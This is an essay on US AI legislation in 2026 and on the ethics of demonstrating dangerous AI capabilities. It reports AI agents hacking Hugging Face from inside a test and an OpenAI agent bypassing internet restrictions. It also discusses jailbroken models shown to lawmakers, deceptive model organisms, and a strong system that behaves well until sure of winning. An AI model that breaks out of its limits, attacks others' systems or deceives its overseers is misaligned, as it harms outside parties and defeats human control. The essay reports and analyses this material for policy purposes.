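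The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a reportable incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill covers systems companies offer to others. The attack began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. To be covered, an operator must also have earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, and an unreleased model has no sales.

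This mismatch suggests that Lieu and Moran had written most of the bill before they knew what had happened. Two days is also very little time to draft a bill. The attack probably gave them a good moment to introduce it, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

The exemption for tests helps avoid discouraging companies from running them. But the Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company, so it was no longer just a test result. A rule could exempt whatever a model does inside a closed test and still cover anything it does to other people's computers.

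The House's main bill on audits, the FRONTIER Act, also came out in late July. As introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, it would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". It developed from a draft they had published in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill itself to June, but its number, H.R. 9925, comes after the Kill Switch Act's, H.R. 9917. Either way, Obernolte and Trahan had done much of the work before OpenAI's disclosure.

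The attack had a clearer effect on what lawmakers said. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent incidents "have removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on computer infrastructure. Pressing for a vote on a stalled bill and saying that an event has settled the matter are both possible signs of the event's influence. But Hawley and Blumenthal were already convinced, and the leaders they wrote to did not give them a vote.

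Some newer proposals fit the incidents more closely. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers, and Trahan has a similar bill in the House. The break-ins seem to have given lawmakers a more specific idea of what to regulate, though none of the proposals had become law.

### State laws that were already moving

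Illinois signed a law on AI audits on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack could not have led to the law. Mythos Preview could have influenced it, but so could years of campaigning for state AI laws.

California followed on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed a bill on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* calls it the first such state law. Coxon's warning came the same week, but the legislature had finished its session on 31 August, so the warning can't have influenced the legislature's vote, though it might have made Newsom's decision easier. The July and August disclosures came early enough to affect both. OpenAI announced its support for the bill at about the time Newsom's office announced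 the signing, so the company's support probably made little difference.

Illinois and California passed laws on audits, but Congress didn't. Legislators in all three places read the same news, so differences in their politics must explain the different outcomes.

### The response to Coxon

Coxon's accusations spread quickly on the social media platform X. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, called Coxon "correct" in a post there and estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, asked for a special session on AI.

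Coxon's warning seems to have moved politicians partly because a demonstration of the danger came first. AI company employees had already asked for a right to warn the public in 2024, but nobody could then point to AI agents that had attacked a real company. By September 2026, lawmakers could connect Coxon's fears with something that had already happened. Hawley sent OpenAI a list of questions about Hugging Face in the same week, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The approaching elections gave politicians another reason to speak about the subject.

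Campaigners also presented the incidents and the warnings together. On 16 September twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), that cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" as grounds for binding federal standards. The letter alone does not show which of the two mattered more, and its signatories may not have known.

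Despite the surge of interest, Congress was soon running out of time to act before the elections. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was already negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for Congress to act before the elections as "essentially shut".

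The senators' draft would impose a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a further power to block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

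Coxon increased the pressure on these senators, who had already begun their work. Thune had told Reuters in July that the bill would address catastrophic risks. By November, Cruz was hoping for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. On 23 and 24 September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in December.

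### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They took at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring report that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

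That question combined two worries, so someone who fears AI agents and someone who fears a higher electricity bill would give the same answer. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that the data centres themselves mattered a great deal to them. Worries about jobs may have influenced voters too, and messages on that theme did well in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. The exit poll therefore shows that voters cared about AI, but not that the events at Hugging Face changed their votes.

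Public worry about the speed of AI was widespread before the election. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* cites a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. We can't say how high the figure would have been without the incidents, because there is no comparable country where they didn't happen.

The election visibly affected one important dispute, over whether a federal law should override state laws. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden them for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The bill that followed in July would still have barred states from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and openness about risk. On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would keep stricter state laws and override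 only weaker ones.

The election explains this change better than the July incidents do, since it left Trahan needing fewer Republican votes in the House. The incidents don't explain it well because the bill introduced after them still limited the states. By early December Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan on the new version.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats can't pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump can also veto a bill. Overriding him takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every Democrat agreed. By the end of 2026, most links in the six-link chain from demonstration to rule had become fairly strong, but adoption was still weak. Congress had seen the evidence, many members believed it and considered it urgent, and several had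 drafted measures.

### Did the same events also work against regulation?

Trump and his allies cited the race with China to argue that Congress should be restrained in regulating AI. On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump said the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a hoax, and claimed that President Xi had promised not to stand in AI's way. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Trump's opposition as part of the background to Congress's failure to agree.

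The two governments talked despite the race argument. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the presidents had agreed on the need for safety measures. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. The commitment to keep talking is also voluntary.

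On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

The accord probably didn't take the place of a law in 2026, because Johnson had signalled more than two weeks earlier that the House would not act before the election. It could still do so in 2027 if companies that have hired auditors tell Congress that it needn't make audits compulsory. But it could also make a law more likely. Once six companies have paid for audits, they lose less from a law that requires them and gain more from making competitors pay too, just as DNA suppliers that already screened their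 orders had reason to want compulsory screening.

Compulsory and voluntary measures had become hard to tell apart. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. After what happened to Fable 5, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. If so, the government has gained real influence over releases without publishing standards that a company could rely on or a later president would have to follow.

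The government also wanted some of these capabilities for itself. Its dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's models. Order 14409 tells agencies to expand their use of AI for cyber defence and gives them a role in choosing which trusted partners receive powerful models early. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned in Tom's Hardware that this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A government that uses a dangerous capability has good reason to control who else gets it, but less reason to prevent its development. The June order fits this pattern because it was about foreigners' access to the models, not whether Anthropic should have built them.

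A classified benchmark with a secret threshold would also prevent the public from checking whether officials have let a dangerous model through or singled out a company they dislike. Some secrecy is still sensible, because publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers.

Companies may also have reduced the pressure for rules by stopping some work themselves. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause and reportedly shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

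Lawmakers might conclude from these pauses that companies can be trusted to stop when they should, or that the danger is serious, since a company loses time and money by pausing. The second conclusion seems to have been at least as common. Calls for rules grew in the three weeks after OpenAI's August announcement, and the twenty organisations argued in September that voluntary steps reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". There is no sign that the pauses caused Congress to drop a bill. In August, at least, they were also too short for a legislature to have passed anything before companies restarted.

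A federal law could weaken regulation too, if Congress responds to an alarming event by replacing strong state rules with weaker national ones. The Senate draft would override state laws on AI, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Companies reasonably object to following many different laws, but a weak federal law would first remove protections that people in states with strict rules already had.

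### What was binding on 1 December?

Illinois and California had enacted audit laws, but new laws in both states take effect the following January unless the legislature chooses another date. SB 53, the AI safety law already in force in California, and the EU's first legal duties for developers of the most powerful models both dated from 2025, so neither could have resulted from the events of 2026.

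The table uses the outcome scale for the main measures of the year.

| Measure | Position on 1 December 2026 | Step | Link to the year's events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | In force, but optional for developers | Voluntary commitment | Strong link to Mythos Preview |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Successor on sale since September | Enforced on one company, no general rule | Reported jailbreak, during a wider dispute |
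| Illinois audit law, 6 July | Signed | Binding rule once in force | Earlier than the Hugging Face attack |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | In a House committee | Proposal | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, probably drafted before |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan rewriting it | Proposal | Grew out of a June draft |
| California audit law, 9 September | Signed | Binding rule once in force | Legislature finished before Coxon's warning |
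| Senate duty of care, September | No agreed bill | Proposal | Talks began by July; Coxon added pressure |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | In committee in both houses | Proposal | Followed the incidents and Coxon |
| US–China dialogue, September | Agreement to talk | Voluntary commitment | Included a channel for AI incidents |
| White House accord, 29 September | Signed, with no legal force | Voluntary commitment | Followed the incidents and Coxon |
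| Anthropic's draft bill, by November | Shared privately | Short of a formal proposal | Based on a June framework |

The US government did issue one new binding rule on AI in November, but not in response to a dangerous capability. After American officials concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, politicians of both parties demanded tighter control of advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. As with the shutdown of Fable 5, the government could act quickly because it already had the power to control exports.

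The proposals became more specific on 3 December, when the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies still face no legal penalty for missing them.

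In the same week, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release, and two Democrats and a Republican in the House published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The liability provision appears to fit the Hugging Face attack better than the Kill Switch Act does.

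Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of these proposals, and note that the SAFE draft, Schiff's bill and the new FRONTIER Act would not override stricter state laws. But most of the SAFE draft's rules would apply only 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027 and Trump signed it, developers would have until September 2028 to comply. The commerce secretary, though, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

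## Should a dangerous capability be demonstrated, when, and to whom?

A researcher who finds that an AI model can do something dangerous could say nothing, brief a few officials privately, tell the people who can defend against it, or demonstrate it publicly. Her choice affects who learns about the capability and who can check her claim.

### Who learns what?

If someone who finds a dangerous capability shows it to nobody, rivals and criminals learn nothing from her, but neither do lawmakers. She can still warn lawmakers in words. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, did this in Britain. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 of the group's first 140 briefings were with elected members or peers, not just their staff. The group asked them to take a public stance, so that lawmakers would know their colleagues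 were worried too. ControlAI counts more than 110 British lawmakers as supporters and says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill that the group drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

So argument alone can lead to a proposal, the second step on the outcome scale. The lawmakers could question the argument but had no result to check. They had also read years of news about AI, including reports of other people's demonstrations, so ControlAI's experience doesn't show that demonstrations are unnecessary.

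A private briefing gives a few officials something to look at. In 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande took a box of test tubes to a White House meeting. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes held the ingredients for a possible pandemic pathogen, which an AI chatbot had told him how to make. Kevin Esvelt, who helped design the demonstration, had left the ingredients unassembled, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The officials learned that a chatbot could give such instructions, but not whether a novice could follow them. The briefing may have contributed to President Biden's DNA screening rules that October, but biologists had been asking for such rules for years.

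In a closed session in April 2026, members of the House of Representatives questioned AI models that had no safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Members could see that removing safeguards changes what a model will answer, but not whether the answers would work or were any better than the results of a web search. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so members couldn't ask another expert to repeat the test.

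An expert can also report a dangerous capability only to the developer. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was testing an unreleased chatbot when it described how to alter a pathogen and release it on public transport. He told The New York Times that the company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. His confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so outsiders can't check whether he is right.

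Disclosing a dangerous capability to defenders first gives the details to people who can repair the weakness. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by giving companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google early access through Project Glasswing (*Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The public learned that the model could find serious flaws, but not where most of them were.

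Defenders can check such a claim better than the public can. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Anthropic says that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were serious. If the same proportion of all 6,202 are serious, the model found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

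Critics outside the project had much less evidence to examine. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for publishing no steps for reproducing its results while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The critic also claims that cheap public models can reproduce the showcase results. If so, attackers could already find many of the same flaws, and restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped.

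A public demonstration can reach anyone, including people who want to misuse the capability. CivAI, a nonprofit that builds interactive demonstrations of AI, offers versions to the public as well as to invited audiences. It calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand." The evidence is incontrovertible about what the software does on screen, but someone who watches a chatbot write an attack plan still doesn't know whether the plan would succeed.

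Someone who demonstrates a dangerous capability can publish the conclusion and restrict the evidence. The New York Times showed chatbot transcripts about biological weapons to seven experts and withheld the most dangerous details from its readers. Some of the experts were alarmed, but the AI companies replied that the transcripts lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Readers could not tell who was right, but they knew that people without a stake in the companies had seen the evidence.

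### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a good rule would be worth 100, a race would cost 60 and serious misuse would cost 80. Let g be the amount a demonstration adds to the chance of the rule, r the chance that it starts a race, and m the chance that it leads to misuse. Its net value is

100g − 60r − 80m

A public showing raises the chance that the rule is adopted by 15 percentage points, with a 10 percent chance of a race and a 5 percent chance of misuse. A private briefing raises the chance of adoption by 7 points, with a 3 percent chance of a race and a 1 percent chance of misuse. In the last column, the public showing's chance of misuse is doubled to 10 percent.

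| | Private briefing | Public showing | Public showing with twice the misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chance of a rule | +7 | +15 | +15 |
| Race | −1.8 | −6 | −6 |
| Misuse | −0.8 | −4 | −8 |
| Net value | 4.4 | 5 | 1 |

Under the initial assumptions, the public showing is slightly better than the private briefing, but it is much worse if its misuse risk doubles. The private briefing is better once that risk exceeds 5.75 percent. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within one percentage point, so a researcher shouldn't choose a public showing just because a calculation like this slightly favors it.

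She would do better to look for ways to reduce the risks. For example, she could tell defenders first. If their repairs cut the misuse risk of a later public demonstration from 5 to 2 percent, the demonstration's net value would rise to 7.4. This works only if somebody can repair the weakness.

The order matters because a researcher can follow a private briefing with a public demonstration but can't take back a public demonstration. Officials would find it harder to ignore her if she told them at the briefing that she would publish her conclusions in six months, much as Google's Project Zero sets deadlines for software companies.

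Staying silent has a net value of zero in this example, but only if nothing else would happen. If another laboratory is about to publish the same result, staying silent prevents little harm and means losing the chance to warn defenders first.

### Too early or too late

An early demonstration tends to look contrived, because a weak AI system can do something alarming only if researchers make the task easy. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes this problem in tests for biological weapons risk. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may still be harmless, because it could answer biology questions without being able to make a virus. When models pass one test, sceptics can reasonably ask for a harder one.

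This has since happened. At the time of the post, AI models were much worse than PhD researchers at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The New York Times reports that ChatGPT later beat 94 percent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. The companies still dispute that their chatbots give people enough help to cause harm, and some research supports them. That research, which includes a study backed by AI companies, found that chatbots can teach novices some laboratory skills but don't help much with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus.

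If a demonstrator waits until the evidence is overwhelming, it might be too late to restrain the technology. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to development of the most advanced AI. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let countries inspect one another.

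This plan depends on training being hard to hide. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government has to watch far more places once a dangerous model exists. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other countries, because developers make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. The largest freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary computer drive.

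Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 370 after three years at the slowest rate, or about three after two years at the fastest. A limit on large training runs would then no longer stop people from training such a model.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Others, such as the political influence of AI companies, are reversible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also warns that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities spread.

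The most convincing proof that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a model that could cause one, but by then the easiest time to act would have passed. Demonstrating a weaker capability earlier leaves more time but convinces fewer people. Vannevar Bush saw a similar problem in 1952, when he wanted to propose a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before the first one took place.

Suppose a crude demonstration now would add 15 percentage points to the chance of a rule, and a realistic one in two years would add 25. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that restraint becomes impossible, the later demonstration is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 25, or about 20 points, so waiting is better. If the yearly chance is 30 percent, the later demonstration is worth only about 12 points, so demonstrating now is better.

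Barnett doesn't estimate this yearly chance. He advises governments to act early because they may not notice a point of no return until they have passed it. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. But the same uncertainty means the point of no return could be decades away, so uncertainty alone can't justify expensive measures.

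Barnett's case depends on the measures being cheap, and some are. Governments could require companies to report AI capabilities and incidents, or fund research on monitoring chips, at little cost. Limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers, which he also suggests, would be much more expensive for countries and companies that don't want to depend on a few American data centres. Still, he makes a good case for passing inexpensive preparatory rules before anyone has a perfect demonstration. His argument gives less support to staging frightening demonstrations early, since a false alarm could make people ignore the next warning.

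### Designing the demonstration

A demonstrator should start by finding out what her audience doubts. Some people doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to be dangerous. Others accept that it will, but think companies would never release a dangerous system or that governments would stop them. Showing the second group a more capable model won't change their minds, because they never doubted the capability.

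The test should then be as close to real conditions as safety allows. For biological weapons, Planned Obsolescence suggests a trial in which people without training try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each person would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. An expert would supervise them, and a trusted team working with the police could carry out the most dangerous steps separately. This trial would come much closer than another written exam to settling whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons.

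Such a trial has to be large enough to detect a small but important effect. If AI allowed one novice in 20 to succeed, a group of 20 would have a 36 percent chance of producing no successes. In a group of 100, that chance would be below 1 percent. Even a 5 percent success rate would be alarming if thousands of people had access to the same model.

A second team with no financial interest in the result should repeat the demonstration, preferably before lawmakers see it, and should be free to make the test harder. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding evaluators outside the leading AI companies over the long term and keeping some tests secret. Several independent groups should have access to the secret tests, since the public can't check them.

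The demonstrator should also state the limit of her claim in the same sentence as the result. "The model copied itself to an undefended computer when we told it to" is less exciting than "AI can escape", but critics can't refute it by pointing out that the computer was undefended.

Lawmakers who see a convincing result will ask what they should do about it, so the demonstrator needs to have a measure ready that addresses the danger she has shown. After a demonstration of self-replication, for example, she could propose that companies report any unauthorised copying of a model and check who rents large amounts of computing power. A bill to ban all advanced AI would be hard to justify with that experiment alone.

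Ideally, she would agree with sceptics beforehand on what result would justify the measure. A company that has accepted a test can't easily dismiss it as unrealistic after its model passes. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director (Painter, 2025), describes company policies that work this way, though a trigger rule in law would be firmer. The parties would still have to agree on a threshold, which is easier to debate before anyone knows whose product will exceed it. Planned Obsolescence leaves open whether drastic action would be justified if 5 percent of novices succeeded, or 50 percent.

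### If the risk is existential

People have made many technologies safer by investigating accidents, but an existential accident might leave no one to investigate it. Barnett and Scher point out that an AI emergency could serve as a warning shot "only if humanity survives" it, so they suggest that researchers build harmless demonstrations and controlled scenarios that would convince people of the danger before an uncontrollable system causes harm.

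One example is a "model organism", an AI system that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous tendency so that they can study it. A small model of this kind might lie to its supervisors in a sealed test. The test could show that such behaviour is possible and that standard safety checks miss it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

Safe demonstrations can reveal more if weak systems fail in the same way as strong ones, because researchers can then learn about a catastrophe from small failures. But Soares and Yudkowsky fear that a strong system might behave well until it was sure of winning. In that case, we would learn little from reassuring tests, and lawmakers would have to rely more on argument.

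Helping a rival also does more harm when the risk is existential. In the worked example, suppose that the harm from starting a race is now 600 instead of 60, because the race might end in extinction. If a rule that would prevent this is worth 1,000, the public showing has a net value of 86 and the private briefing 51. Both values are far higher than before, and the public showing is clearly better.

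But suppose the rule would bind only one country's companies and is worth 200, because foreign developers could still cause the disaster. The public showing then has a net value of −34 and the private briefing −5, so doing neither is better. The danger of extinction is therefore a strong reason for a demonstration only if the rule would also restrain rivals, or at least make an agreement with them more likely.

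It may make sense to show the results of a demonstration privately to a rival government as well as to one's own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest. Two governments could run the same test on their own models and compare results without sharing methods for making those models more dangerous. They would still have to trust each other not to hide their best systems.

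### Is it right to create a danger in order to prove it?

Testing an existing model is easier to justify than creating a new danger. Millions of people may already be using the model, and a developer can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. A researcher who trains a model to be better at hacking, or makes a virus more contagious, introduces a danger that didn't exist. Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiments did this, although he also had scientific reasons for them.

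The strongest objection to demonstrating a dangerous capability is that other people bear the risk without agreeing to it. Even a sincere and careful demonstrator can be wrong about her precautions. In 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test meant to improve its safety. The demonstrator also has reasons to overestimate the benefit, because a dramatic result could bring her funding and fame as well as lead to a law.

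This problem gets worse when many people can make the same decision. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous system to demonstrate the danger, and none of them should. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to go ahead, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It is a good reason to require approval from people outside the laboratory who would gain nothing from a dramatic result.

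People often defend demonstrations by arguing that others will build the capability anyway, so it is better for a responsible group to do it first and warn everyone. Whether this is true depends on how soon others would build it. If a criminal could produce the same result next week with a public model, a careful researcher adds little danger by showing it today. But if others would need two years, she brings both the danger and the warning forward by two years. She then needs some reason to think that lawmakers and defenders will use that time better than attackers and rivals.

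The reply can also be self-fulfilling. If every laboratory builds a dangerous system because it expects the others to, they will all end up with one. The biologists who gave up their work on mirror life showed that researchers can sometimes choose to stop, though stopping was easier for them because nobody was close to succeeding.

Letting harm happen in order to persuade people is even harder to defend. A researcher might learn that criminals are about to use an AI system to attack a hospital, and stay silent because she thinks the deaths would finally lead to a law that saves many more people. She would be using the patients as evidence, without their knowledge, when she could have protected them.

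Even someone who cares only about how many lives are saved could not defend her unless she knew that the attack would lead to a good law, that nothing less harmful would do so, and that the damage would stay limited. Past disasters give her little reason for such confidence. If people discovered what she had done, they would also have good reason to distrust the next person who warned them about AI. She could instead warn the hospital, help to stop the attack, and show lawmakers the evidence of what nearly happened.
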